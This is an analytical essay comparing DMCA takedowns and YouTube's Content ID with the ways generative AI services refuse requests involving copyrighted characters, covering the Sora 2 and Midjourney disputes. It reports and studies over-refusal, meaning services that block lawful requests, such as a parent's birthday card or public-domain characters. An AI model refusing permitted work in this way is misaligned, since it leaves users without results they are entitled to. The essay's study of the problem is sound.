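# Whose complaints shape what generative models refuse to produce

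## How complaints became upload filters, and how refusals differ

Generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators, refuse some of their users' requests. Many of these refusals concern dangers such as weapons or malicious software. Others concern rights owned by somebody outside the conversation, as when a user asks for a pop song's lyrics or a picture of a cartoon character. A *rights holder* is the owner of a copyright or of another right, such as control over the use of a person's likeness.

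Since the mid-2000s, rights holders have pressed upload platforms, which host users' videos and music, to keep out unlicensed material. The platforms responded with *filters*, software that checks each upload and can block it. The best known is YouTube's Content ID. Critics say such filters serve large companies best and lead to *over-blocking*, the blocking of lawful material. It is harder to establish whether complaints now shape AI refusals in the same way, because a refusal leaves much less evidence than a blocked video does.

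### Notice and takedown

A website that stores its users' files risks having to pay damages if some of them infringe copyright. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which the US Congress passed in 1998, offers such sites a *safe harbour* under Section 512 of *Title 17* of the U.S. Code. A site owes no money for what users store there if it meets certain conditions. One condition is that it promptly removes material when a *claimant*, a person or company alleging infringement, complains. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* stresses that compliance is voluntary. A site that ignores a complaint breaks no rule, but it gives up its protection and could be held liable in court.

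The procedure runs as follows.

1. The claimant sends a notice to the site's designated agent. It identifies the work and the offending file, and includes a statement of good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law authorises the use.
2. The site removes the file "expeditiously". The statute sets no number of hours.
3. The site tells the uploader.
4. The uploader may send a counter-notice, swearing to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The uploader must also give a name, address and telephone number, and agree to the jurisdiction of a federal court.
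5. The site passes this on to the claimant and restores the file after 10 to 14 business days, unless the claimant has filed a lawsuit in the meantime.

No neutral party reviews the file before a lawsuit. The site has good reason to remove first, since section 512 also shields it from the uploader's claims over a good-faith removal, even if the material turns out to be lawful. The uploader swears under penalty of perjury to a belief that the removal was wrong, while the claimant swears only to having authority to act for the owner and states, without that oath, a belief that the use infringes.

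*Lenz v. Universal Music*, a 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, illustrates what a takedown is like for an uploader. In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her two young children dancing in the kitchen to a Prince song. An assistant in Universal's legal department, who searched YouTube for Prince songs every day, put it on a list of more than 200 videos for removal. YouTube took it down and emailed Lenz on 5 June. She sent a counter-notice two days later, but Universal objected that she had not properly sworn it. With help from a lawyer working for free, she sent another on 27 June, and the video was back up in mid-July.

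Section 512(f) is supposed to deter bad notices. Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes must pay the resulting damages. Lenz sued under it, and the Ninth Circuit held that a claimant must consider *fair use*, the US rule that permits some unlicensed uses such as parody and criticism, before sending a notice. But it also held that the claimant needs only a subjective belief that the use is unlawful, which has deprived the first holding of most of its effect. The law professor Goldman (2025), in *In 512(f), the “F” Stands for “Futility”*, describes a dispute between two YouTubers that, unusually, went to trial. The judge called it a close case but ruled for the sender of the notices, crediting evidence that she had run Google searches for "fair use". Goldman's list of earlier cases includes a few wins for recipients of notices, one of them at trial and upheld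 on appeal, but he considers the subjective standard almost impossible to overcome.

A more recent ruling supports his point. In 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts sided with a public-access television station whose takedown notices had briefly shut down a local news channel on YouTube, days before an election. The EFF, the digital-rights group that represents the channel and plans to appeal, says the court accepted the station's belief that the videos were not fair use, although the court itself "would have reached the opposite conclusion."

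### Why YouTube went further than the law

This procedure does not require a filter. Under section 512(m), a site keeps its safe harbour whether or not it monitors what users post. In March 2006 Jawed Karim, one of YouTube's founders, wrote in an internal report that the company had no legal duty to monitor but would benefit from removing, before anyone complained, whatever was "blatantly illegal and likely to attract criticism".

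Companies that owned copyrights criticised notice and takedown because it leaves the owner to find each infringing file and to search again after the next upload. Viacom, the media group behind MTV and Comedy Central, employed dozens of people to do this and spent "hundreds of thousands of dollars a month", its chief executive complained in Fortune's *Viacom vs. Google* (2007). On 13 March 2007 Viacom sued YouTube and Google, which had bought YouTube four months earlier. The suit sought $1 billion and, as the Los Angeles Times (2007) reported, demanded that YouTube use technology to prevent or remove infringing posts.

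Viacom's lawsuit probably did not start YouTube's work on a video filter, but it made abandoning that work much riskier. YouTube launched the filter in October 2007. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft by Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), describes Content ID as a response to legal pressure from major rights holders, citing Viacom's suit and similar threats from music labels. YouTube's court brief, however, dates the first background work on video matching to autumn 2006 and active development to January 2007, two months before Viacom sued. As the defendant, YouTube had good reason to date this work early. But the brief also describes a history of complaints before the suit. Record labels suggested an audio-matching product called Audible Magic in spring 2006, and Hollywood's trade association opened talks about copyright protection that April. In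 February 2007 Viacom demanded the removal of over 100,000 videos, including, by YouTube's account, tens of thousands of music videos that Viacom did not own and had claimed because they carried an MTV logo.

BetaNews' *Google Launches New Copyright Protection on YouTube* (2007) quotes Google describing the filter as going "above and beyond our legal responsibilities". Public Knowledge (2007), a consumer-rights group, called the launch "a sad development" and said the entertainment industry had pressured Google into a system that could restrict lawful videos.

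The courts largely agreed with Google on the law. A trial judge ruled for YouTube in 2010. Two years later the appeals court in New York sent the case back but upheld the judge's main point. Judge Cabranes (2012), in *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.*, wrote that a site loses the safe harbour if it knows of specific infringing items, and that a general awareness of infringement is not enough. The court was concerned about the founders' emails, from which a jury might conclude that they had known about particular clips. In one exchange, Steve Chen argued for leaving up a CNN clip until the network sent a *cease-and-desist letter*, a lawyer's demand that conduct stop. The trial judge ruled for YouTube again, as Courthouse News reported, and the parties settled in March 2014, without any payment according to Weiss (2014), in *Google, Viacom Settle Suit Regarding YouTube*. Although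 Viacom never won the point in court, YouTube had by then been running the Content ID filter for more than six years.

Fear of damages was only part of the reason for the filter, which also turned complainants into business partners. By 2010 more than 1,000 media companies used it, and Google's *Broadcast Yourself* (2010), a public defence against Viacom's suit, said most of them preferred earning money from users' clips to blocking them. Viacom, in a statement printed in Computerwoche's *Google, Viacom snarl at each other over YouTube case*, accused YouTube of "holding copyright protection as ransom for a license". The charge looks weak for Content ID itself, because Viacom signed up in February 2008 under an agreement that let it block or track videos without licensing anything. The dispute over the preceding months, when YouTube had only Audible Magic, is harder to judge from one side's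 brief.

### What Content ID does with an upload

A rights holder that YouTube has approved supplies a *reference file*, such as a song recording or a copy of a film. The rights holder also specifies the countries where it holds the rights and what should happen when a user's upload matches the file.

The software reduces the reference file to a *fingerprint*, a compact numerical summary of how the recording sounds or looks. The fingerprint is designed to still match after someone trims, recompresses or retitles the recording. YouTube was already using *hashes* in 2007 to stop people from re-uploading removed videos, but a hash identifies one exact file, so changing a single frame defeats it. YouTube fingerprints every upload and searches for overlaps with its reference files. For music, according to Arnórsson and colleagues, who draw on a patent by Google employees, the system searches first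 for the same recording and, failing that, for the same melody, so it can catch cover versions.

When the software finds a match, it applies the option the rights holder chose in advance, which can be to block the video, track it (leave it up and collect viewing figures) or take the advertising revenue. Nobody at the rights holder has to watch the video first, and nobody makes the statement of good-faith belief that a section 512 notice would require for that video.

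An accurate match can therefore still produce a wrong claim, because the software can detect that two recordings overlap but not who owns them. YouTube does not require an expiry date for the copyright, so a work that has entered the public domain can keep generating claims until the owner updates the entry or an uploader objects. Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* describes a news channel that supplied a reference file containing NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover. The system then made claims against everyone else who had used the footage, including NASA.

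An uploader who objects files a dispute, and the claimant decides it. The claimant has 30 days to release the claim or reinstate it, and the claim is released if the claimant doesn't respond. If the claimant reinstates it, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant then has 7 days to either release the claim or send a formal removal request under the DMCA. A successful request takes the video down and puts a copyright strike on the uploader's channel, and an uploader with enough strikes can lose the account. The case enters the statutory procedure, with its counter-notice and its deadline for a lawsuit, only at this stage. Even then, YouTube screens counter-notices for completeness and a clear explanation, and rejects most of them.

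In the United States all of this remains a private arrangement that the law does not require, but the European Union has written the requirement into law. Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive treats a large content-sharing platform as itself communicating its users' uploads to the public, which makes it directly liable for unlicensed works. To escape liability, the platform must make best efforts to get a licence and to keep out specific works for which rights holders have supplied the necessary information. It must also remove other works promptly on notice and try to stop them from coming back. The article does not use the word "filter", but the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2022 that a platform with a very large volume of uploads cannot comply without automatic recognition tools. Unlike section 512, the directive also forbids platforms to block lawful quotation, criticism or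 parody, and requires them to offer users a complaint procedure with human review.

### Where a generative service can refuse

When a request arrives, an image generator or chatbot has no uploaded file to compare. The company that runs it can still place a refusal at several points, some of which it can change much faster than others.

The earliest point at which a developer can intervene is the training data. An image model learns from an enormous collection of captioned pictures. If the developer removes the pictures of Elsa, the heroine of Disney's 2013 film *Frozen*, the model will draw her badly or not at all. This is more an inability than a refusal. The removal is also incomplete, because Elsa appears on lunchboxes and in party photographs whose captions never mention her. Restoring the pictures' effect may require training the model again.

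Developers then train the model further on examples of good and bad answers, and can reward it for declining certain requests. This gives the model a tendency to decline them, but it may decline a request in one wording and fulfil it in another. It may also decline other requests that nobody had in mind.

The *system prompt* works much faster. It is a set of instructions that the developer places before each user's request, usually out of the user's sight. If the developer adds an instruction not to draw film characters, it can take effect the same day, and deleting it undoes the change.

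Filters are separate from the model. A prompt filter checks the request before the model receives it. It may be a classifier, which is a smaller model that sorts requests into acceptable and unacceptable, or just a list of blocked names. A list is cheap, and an employee handling a complaint can add a name in a minute. But it matches only names, so blocking "Elsa" stops a request for a card for a child called Elsa and allows one for the ice queen with the blonde braid. An output filter checks the finished picture or text before the user sees it. This is the closest equivalent to Content ID, because there is a finished work to examine, and a company could compare it with reference pictures from rights holders.

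Companies can use several of these methods at once, and a user who receives a refusal can seldom tell which one produced it. The quick methods are the most promising for tracing the influence of complaints. If a name appears on a blocklist the week after a lawyer's letter, that is decent evidence of a connection. It is much harder to link a complaint to a slight rise in refusals between model versions, because so much else changed in the same training run.

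### One birthday card, uploaded and then requested

Suppose a parent makes a video birthday card for a child, with a home-made drawing of Elsa and half a minute of "Let It Go" from the *Frozen* soundtrack, and uploads it to YouTube for the grandparents. Content ID will probably ignore the drawing, since it matches no reference file. But if Disney has supplied the song recording, the software will find the overlap and apply whatever policy Disney chose in advance. Disney may have chosen to leave the card up and collect any advertising revenue.

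If Disney chose to block the birthday card, YouTube tells the parent about the claim, and the parent can cut the song or dispute the claim. The card may or may not be fair use, since it earns no money but doesn't comment on the song. If Disney rejects both the dispute and the appeal, it must send a formal removal request. If the parent then files a valid counter-notice, Disney has ten business days to sue, or the card goes back up. Many parents would give up well before that, if only to avoid a strike. Still, they have a way to contest the block, and the card still exists at the end of the process.

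Now suppose the parent asks an image generator for a birthday card with Elsa from *Frozen* holding a cake. The service replies that it cannot draw copyrighted characters, or it returns, without comment, a blonde princess who resembles Elsa but isn't her. Either way, the parent sees no claimant's name. Disney may have demanded this result, or the developer's lawyers may have guessed what Disney would demand. Or nobody may have decided anything about Elsa, and the model may have generalised too far from its training.

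The parent has nowhere to send an objection. A counter-notice under section 512 must identify the material that the site removed and where it appeared, and here there is neither. Whether section 512 applies to AI output at all is a separate question. A developer may offer a button for reporting a bad answer, but it need not respond, and Disney faces no deadline. The output filter is a partial exception, because a picture existed briefly on the company's servers and the company could in principle release it. But the parent never saw the picture and would have trouble asking for it.

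Content ID also blocks first and leaves context for later, and it matches a film critic's excerpt as readily as a pirate's copy. But it starts with a narrow factual question that anyone can check, which is whether a file contains part of a particular recording. It leaves the legal question, whether the uploader had permission or a right to use the recording, to the dispute stage, when a person can watch the finished video. A service that refuses at the prompt has to settle both questions at once from a sentence of text. It cannot tell whether the parent will print one card or sell ten thousand, or whether the next user wants Elsa for a parody. The refusal covers every picture that might have answered the request, and there is no later stage at which anyone separates the lawful ones from the unlawful.

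In other respects a refusal is the milder measure. It doesn't delete anything a user has published or put a strike on their account. The news channel in Massachusetts lost access to all its videos just before an election, while the parent loses a minute and can reword the request, try another service or draw the card by hand. But people who can reword a request have little reason to contest the refusal, so mistakes go largely unrecorded. Google can publish figures on claims and disputes because each one has a file, a claimant and a date attached. A refused birthday card leaves at most an entry in the developer's private logs, which may not mention Disney.

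## The view that AI refusals will repeat the history of platform filters

Several critics of upload filters expect generative AI services to block lawful expression too. The legal scholar Geddes (2024) argues in *How Art Became Posthuman* that copyright law tends to expand when a new copying technology appears, and that overzealous enforcement then suppresses lawful expression. Geddes writes that generative AI "is shaping up to be no different" because many services already block or rewrite prompts automatically, even though fair use depends on the facts of each case.

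In *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic*, Hogg and Garcia (2026) write, "We've already seen how this story goes." Garcia works for Public Knowledge, the group that lamented the launch of YouTube's filter in 2007. Besides the Lenz video, Hogg and Garcia cite a record label that used the DMCA to take down a Harvard professor's lecture on remix culture because it contained short clips of a band's music. They mainly criticize the NO FAKES Act, a US bill on AI replicas of people's voices and likenesses. The EFF also opposes the bill, and called it "a supercharged version of the already flawed copyright takedown regime" in June 2026, as a Senate committee vote approached.

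These warnings are mostly about what Congress might impose. *From Upload to Output Filters* (De Cock, 2025) compares upload filters and output filters directly. De Cock, who lobbies for technology companies and non-profits, was objecting to a draft EU code that asked AI developers to prevent outputs "identical or recognizably similar" to works in the training data. One objection is the same as the difficulty with the birthday card, that an output filter, unlike an upload filter, has to act before the user has done anything with the picture. De Cock also argues that most AI output stays private and therefore does little harm. This argument is weaker because a private copy can still infringe, as De Cock partly concedes.

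### Collateral censorship and "DMCA-plus"

Legal scholars explained why a company might block too much long before image generators existed. Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, defines *collateral censorship*, a term he credits to the law professor Michael Meyerson, as the state targeting one party to control another party's speech. A newspaper threatened with a libel suit has a stake in defending its reporter's article, but a platform has almost no stake in a stranger's post, so it will also remove what "it fears someone might object to". Losing a few speakers does little damage to its business, while repeated liability for strangers' speech could do a lot.

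In copyright, the state writes the rule and a private claimant decides when to invoke it, but the platform's incentives are the same. Generative AI fits less well. Balkin sees no special problem where the company that faces liability also produces the speech, and an image generator produces the picture. But this exception depends on the publisher's interest in defending what it prints, and an AI company has no more interest in one parent's Elsa card than YouTube has in one home video. It does care about its reputation for giving users what they ask for.

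In *Copyright's Digital Deputies*, Bridy uses the term *DMCA-plus* enforcement for the extra policing that intermediaries agree to do for copyright owners, and divides it into two types. In Type 1, a company that the DMCA covers does more than its safe harbour requires, as YouTube did with Content ID. In Type 2, a company helps although the DMCA doesn't cover it and it isn't liable for its customers' infringements. Bridy complains that users have "no seat at the table" when companies and copyright owners negotiate these arrangements. Sag (2017), in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, points out that automatic enforcement has obvious advantages for both the companies and the copyright owners.

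AI refusals count as DMCA-plus only if they go beyond what the law requires. If a developer would already be liable for an infringing picture, refusing to generate it is ordinary self-protection.

### The price of serving and the price of refusing

The incentive can be written as a formula. Let *B* be what a service gains by answering a request, *p* the chance that the output infringes, and *L* the expected cost to the service if it does. Answering loses money on average when

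*p* × *L* > *B*

so a service that cares only about money refuses whenever *p* is greater than *B*/*L*.

Suppose, for illustration, that an answer is worth $0.05 to the service and that each infringing picture of a big studio's character carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $150,000 claim. The expected loss from each infringing picture, *L*, is then $1.50, so the service refuses any request that is more than 3.3% likely to infringe. Just above that threshold, it refuses about 29 lawful requests for every infringing one.

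An independent illustrator has the same rights but lacks the staff to search for copies and the money to sue. If the chance of a claim is 1 in 10 million, *L* falls to $0.015. Even a picture certain to infringe then costs the service less than the five cents the service earns from it, so the service refuses nothing. The formula thus predicts over-blocking where claimants are large and *under-blocking*, letting infringing material through, where they are small.

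*B* also includes only the company's own gain. A parent might value the birthday card at several dollars, and the public might value a good parody at much more, but *B* includes neither amount unless the company can charge for it.

One simplification matters a great deal for popular characters. US courts award statutory damages per work infringed, up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and not per output. On the figures above, a million infringing pictures of Elsa would bring an expected ten claims and a bill of $1.5 million. If they all copy the same film, a single statutory award covers them. That is at most 15 cents a picture, and the refusal threshold rises from 3.3% to 33%. (The owner can claim actual losses and the infringer's profits instead, and legal fees come on top.)

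It is therefore more realistic to assume that the service makes one decision for each name. If a million people a year ask for Elsa, blocking the name gives up $50,000, which is worthwhile if the chance of a $150,000 award that year is greater than one in three. The illustrator's character may attract only a thousand requests, worth $50 in total, so a chance of one in 3,000 is enough to justify a block. A small claimant who does send a lawyer's letter might then get the character blocked quickly, because hardly anyone would miss it. The bias would come from who complains, and fame would matter less.

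Large claimants would keep some advantages. A studio can sue over a hundred works at once and multiply the possible award by a hundred. Under US law, owners can generally claim statutory damages only for works they registered before the infringement began, and many small artists have not registered theirs.

An early test gives the prediction of bias only slight support. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) prompted 14 image models for 201 characters, celebrities and logos. The researchers work for Sony, itself a large rights holder. They expected the models to refuse famous names more often, since a blocklist is likely to start with those, but the refusal rate was only 1.2 times as high as for less popular ones. Fame is a poor measure of a claimant's size, though, since DC Comics owns both Wonder Woman and the minor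 superhero Zatanna. The researchers also got their "less mainstream" names from a language model, which is unlikely to have suggested truly obscure ones.

Another difficulty with counting refusals is that some have nothing to do with copyright. *Generative Fair Use for All* (Buccafusco, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that won't draw a queer Captain America because it blocks sexual material. The services that Hoag and colleagues tested return the same "content moderation" error whatever the reason, although the team had checked that its prompts contained nothing overtly explicit.

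### Users who can go elsewhere

The argument's weakest assumption is that a refusal costs the service five cents. A user who gets a refusal may take all future requests to a less restrictive rival. Suppose a subscription brings in $240 a year and one refusal in a thousand makes a subscriber cancel. Each refusal then costs another 24 cents, which raises *B* to 29 cents and the threshold for the studio's character from 3.3% to 19%. If one refusal in a hundred loses a subscriber, *B* is $2.45, which is more than *L*, and the service should draw everything users ask for, including Disney's characters.

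YouTube had less reason than AI companies to fear that dissatisfied users would leave. In *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*, Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein (2024) studied 135 videos in which YouTubers complained about copyright enforcement and found that almost none proposed leaving. YouTubers who move to another site leave their audience behind, a loss that someone who only wants a picture from an AI model doesn't face.

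Users also have alternatives. In March 2026 tests by Hoag and colleagues, Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused about 50% of prompts and Stability AI's models about 1%, and the team accessed both companies' models through the same Amazon service. Three models that anyone can download and run refused nothing. This counts against the view that claimants will impose a common rule, because these companies deal with many of the same claimants and have not converged. But it doesn't prove the objection right either. If refusals drove away large numbers of customers, Amazon would have a strong reason to refuse less. Perhaps its customers are mostly businesses that prefer refusals to the risk of being sued themselves. Hoag and colleagues did not measure whether anyone switched models.

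Even when *B* is large, a company may refuse requests if it believes that *L* is larger. Playing with famous characters was one of the most popular uses of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 and helped take it to the top of the App Store charts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*. Yet eight days after the launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that the app was refusing even public-domain characters, such as Steamboat Willie.

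Claimants can also pursue the less restrictive rival. Under the NO FAKES Act, as EFF (2025) describes it, someone who believed an app was making unauthorised replicas could send a takedown notice to the app store or software repository offering it. The bill would cover only tools designed mainly for such replicas or with little other commercial use, which should exclude a general image generator. EFF considers this limit "cold comfort" because an allegation alone would be enough to target a developer.

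### Few claimants, many users

In the 1960s the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Anyone who campaigns for the large group spends their own time and money but gets only a tiny share of the benefit, so most members leave the work to others. If ten million users each lose five cents' worth of pictures, none of them will hire a lawyer, but a studio that stands to lose the same total, $500,000, will.

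The EFF makes a related point in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed in support of the AI company Anthropic. Music publishers want AI companies to buy licences for training data, and the EFF warns of a "veto by the relatively few copyright-holders" in a position to offer them. The brief is about training, not refusals, but the same owners are also well placed to complain about outputs.

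Small artists are also numerous and scattered, and each loses too little to justify suing, so Olson's argument implies that they should do about as badly as users. The conflict is then more between organised owners and everyone else than between artists and the public.

Users do complain, however. Many were openly angry about the Sora restrictions, and Hallinan and colleagues describe a 2016 campaign by YouTubers, under the hashtag #WTFU, that led YouTube's policy team to acknowledge their concerns in a statement. But acknowledging concerns is not the same as changing a rule, and YouTubers have an audience and a financial reason to campaign, unlike a parent whose request for a birthday card was refused. A stronger reply to Olson is that users already have a well-funded ally in the developer, which earns money by answering them. How hard the developer fights for them again depends on *B*,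 so this objection succeeds or fails along with the one about switching.

### Judging each request

A company could reduce over-blocking by reviewing each request. Suppose 10% of the requests for a studio's character would infringe. On the earlier figures, answering all of them loses an average of 10 cents per request, and refusing all of them earns nothing. A reviewer who never made a mistake would let the service answer the lawful 90% and earn an average of 4.5 cents per request received. Review is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than 4.5 cents per request, which is less than any lawyer would charge. The libertarian Cato Institute similarly expects companies that receive notices under the NO FAKES Act to "blindly comply", because assessing each notice would take too many resources.

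Software might be cheap enough to review requests. A second AI model can read a prompt for a fraction of a cent, an option YouTube did not have in 2007. Such a model is limited more by missing information than by a lack of intelligence. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025), a paper on AI models that interpret images, describes how systems that can't tell where material came from or whether it is still under copyright often reject everything. The paper proposes a tool called CopyGuard, which looks for a copyright notice, checks the work's current status and assesses whether the user's request is risky. This should help with works whose copyright has expired, but it does much less for fair use, which can depend on what the user later does with the picture.

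So the blanket rule is less inevitable for AI than it was for early upload filters. But avoiding it depends on developers choosing to build the better tool, and at five cents a request they have little to gain from doing so.

### When claimants stop complaining

If all these premises hold, a company tightens its rules whenever a claimant objects and has little reason to loosen them afterwards. The rules settle when claimants stop complaining, and they may then differ from what the law requires.

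But rights holders may accept payment instead of blocking. *Dams For The Infinite River* (Cooper, 2025) notes that on YouTube they chose to earn money from 90% of Content ID claims in 2024. Cooper also expects strict enforcement to backfire on some owners of AI-remixed works, because users who can't get the real character or song can generate a near-copy that is different enough to be lawful, leaving the owner with neither payment nor credit. If AI repeats YouTube's history, refusals might therefore serve as a bargaining position on the way to licences.

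Sag has come to think that licensing deals combined with some blocking may be the best outcome available. According to Buccafusco, a forthcoming article by Sag argues that this would be better than massive copyright liability. Buccafusco says Sag may be right but credits Geddes with clarifying what the public would lose.

Licensing would also weaken the protection that users get from competition. EFF has argued that if the law required filters, YouTube's dominance "would be assured", since no competitor could afford to pay rights holders as YouTube does. If AI goes the same way, the parent may be able to get a picture of Elsa after all, but only from a company large enough to pay Disney for a license.

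## The view that rights holders' complaints only enforce the law

The film studios hold that an AI company must pay Disney before it draws Elsa, just like anyone else who sells pictures of her. When a studio complains, it is asking the company to stop doing something the company never had the right to do. On this view, the refusals that follow are no more censorship than a T-shirt printer's refusal to print Elsa without a licence.

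The financial incentives created by liability give this view some support. If owners don't complain, a service run only for profit will infringe their rights, and a lawyer's letter can correct that.

### Permission before use

Rights holders made this argument in autumn 2025, when OpenAI launched Sora 2 with an opt-out policy that let protected characters appear until their owners objected. Disney wrote in a letter, quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI*, that it did not have to opt out of anything to keep its rights. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the studios' trade body, demanded "immediate and decisive action".

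Hollywood's talent agencies and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, took the same side. According to CineD, a website for filmmakers, the agency CAA called the app "a serious and harmful risk" to its clients, and the union's president, Sean Astin, said the policy "threatens the economic foundation of our entire industry." Two other agencies, WME and UTA, opted their clients out, a step Disney considered unnecessary.

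Copyright gives its owner the exclusive right to copy and adapt a work, and an owner who does nothing keeps that right. An opt-out policy treats silence as consent. OpenAI also made objecting laborious, because studios had to file individual requests and could not ask for a blanket removal, according to TheWrap. Viacom had a similar grievance against YouTube in 2007, but YouTube could invoke section 512, which can protect sites that host users' uploads. An image generator makes the pictures itself.

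This view is mostly right about copyright, but it leaves out fair use, which requires no permission under the US Copyright Act. It also fits the actors less well than the studios, because copyright doesn't protect a face or a voice. State laws do, to varying extents, and SAG-AFTRA supports the NO FAKES Act because the bill would create a national right. The union would have less need of the bill if its members' complaints only enforced existing law.

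### The case against Midjourney

The studios are now testing their argument in court. On 11 June 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which sells subscriptions to an image generator, in a federal court in California. Warner Bros. Discovery also sued that September, and the court has since combined the two cases. Most earlier lawsuits against AI developers were about copying works to train a model. The studios also object to the training, but they focus on the images Midjourney generates, as Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) pointed out.

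This choice helps them because it remains unsettled whether training is fair use, while infringement is easier to show when an output contains a recognisable Darth Vader. CineD found that lawyers in several newspapers agreed that reproducing distinctive characters in finished outputs almost certainly infringes copyright.

According to the Center for Art Law (2025), Disney and Universal claim that Midjourney infringes directly, by copying, displaying and distributing their characters, and secondarily, by inducing its users to infringe. The studios want damages, up to the statutory maximum for each work according to Piracy Monitor's *Warner Bros. Discovery sues Midjourney AI platform provider for massive copyright infringement*. Disney and Universal also want an injunction requiring Midjourney to adopt technical measures against future infringement, so a judge could order a character filter.

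The direct claim matters most to the rights holders' view. YouTube's users chose the clips they posted, whereas Midjourney's software draws the picture and Midjourney charges for it. JD Supra's *Ruh-Roh! Major Studios Charge AI Generator Midjourney With Copyright Violations* reports that the studios call the service a "virtual vending machine" for infringing copies. Midjourney could object that the user writes the prompt. But the studios also allege that their characters appear when the prompt did not explicitly ask for them, and in those cases the user can hardly be the one who decided to copy the character.

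A company also cannot always rely on its customers' good purposes to justify its copying. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled against a commercial copy shop that had reproduced book excerpts for university courses without permission. The students' educational purpose did not excuse the shop's copying for profit. By the same reasoning, a birthday card that might be fair use if a parent drew it might still be infringing if Midjourney made it for the parent.

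The studios further argue that Midjourney already restricts other content, such as violence and nudity, and could restrict characters in the same way. This is convincing as a claim about technical ability, since software that can recognise a naked body can recognise Bart Simpson, who looks much the same in every picture. But a company that bans nudity usually bans lawful nudity too, because it wants none at all, so its filter only has to recognise what is in the picture. A character filter built the same way would block every image of Bart Simpson, including the lawful ones. If complaints are only to enforce the law, the filter must also distinguish infringing images of him from fair ones, and the comparison with nudity is no reason to think it can.

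The studios say Midjourney ignored the cease-and-desist letters they sent before suing. According to BitDegree, Midjourney complained in its answer to the lawsuit that the studios had never properly reported which images or links were the problem. That would be a serious defect in a section 512 notice. But a list of links can only cover pictures that already exist, and the studios want Midjourney to stop generating new ones. For that purpose, "no pictures of Elsa" is a clear request, but it makes no exception for fair use.

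### Midjourney's defence

Midjourney's main defence is fair use. It says its models learned from billions of public images in a "highly transformative" process, much as human artists learn. According to BitDegree, it also told the court that many of its customers have Disney and Universal email addresses. The comparison with artists is a better defence of the training than of the pictures the models produce, because an artist who learned to draw by copying *Star Wars* posters still can't freely sell portraits of Darth Vader.

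In 2026 Midjourney cited the studios' own use of AI in its defense, arguing that if they train models on other people's work, the industry evidently regards the practice as fair. In June a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some records but rejected Midjourney's broader requests as irrelevant or privileged, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. Сизов (2026) explains in *Midjourney* that the order covered only AI use that led to images and videos for consumers, so the studios did not have to disclose experiments with storyboards.

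Midjourney asked the court on 29 June to review that limit. It wrote that the studios were "engaging in the very conduct they complained about", in a passage quoted in *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026). It also accused them of "unclean hands", a doctrine that lets a court refuse to help a party that has itself behaved wrongly in the matter. David Singer, the studios' lead lawyer, had called the demand for records a "fishing expedition". According to Сизов, Singer also said that the studios don't want to stop AI or close Midjourney and only want it to stop copying their films and shows.

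The records could embarrass the studios and might help Midjourney defend its training, but they would be less help in defending its outputs. A studio that trains a storyboard tool on scraped pictures isn't selling the public someone else's cartoon characters, even if it is being hypocritical.

Midjourney has also tried to narrow the case. In March 2026, in a case involving the internet provider Cox, the Supreme Court limited providers' liability for their customers' infringement. Midjourney relied on that decision in July when it asked the judge to rule in its favour on contributory infringement, a form of secondary liability. The studios answered that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Even if Midjourney wins on this point, it will still face the claim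 of direct infringement.

Judge Kronstadt had not ruled on the motion by mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). The court's most recent reported order, of 29 September, requires Midjourney to copy all the image and video data behind versions 4 to 8 of its image model, and behind its video model, into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. The data includes captions, and if many of them name the characters, the studios can argue that Midjourney could have found and removed the pictures with a text search. The case appears to have been at the same stage in early December 2026, with no decision on infringement or fair use.

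The view that complaints only enforce the law therefore relies, for now, on the studios' own reading of the law. A final judgment would change that, because a judge would have to decide what Midjourney must block, but a private deal would not. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, received a cease-and-desist letter from the MPA in February 2026 and had signed an agreement with it on copyright safeguards by August, according to *生成電影角色引發版權疑慮 字節跳動與好萊塢現達成AI著作權協議* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site ETtoday. The safeguards may match the law closely, but no court had to check that they do.

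### Evidence that models block too little

Rights holders also say, contrary to the critics, that under-blocking is the bigger problem. In October 2026, VN.ai, a start-up that sells checks of AI output for copyright infringement, published some new evidence for this in its first quarterly report, which covered 15 popular models. *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, from the Russian film site Фильм Про, reports that all 15 models produced protected characters at least once when the prompt had not named them, and that Midjourney v8.1 reproduced Hollywood studios' characters most often. Disney and Universal had sued Midjourney more than a year earlier.

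"At least once" is a low bar, however. If a model produces an unrequested character with probability *r* on each prompt, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* prompts is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If a model fails on 1% of prompts, the chance that it fails at least once in 500 prompts is over 99%, and the chance that all 15 models do is about 91%. At a 30% failure rate, it is practically certain that all 15 will fail at least once. The headline result therefore doesn't show whether failures are rare or routine, and Фильм Про gives neither the number of prompts nor the failure rate for any model.

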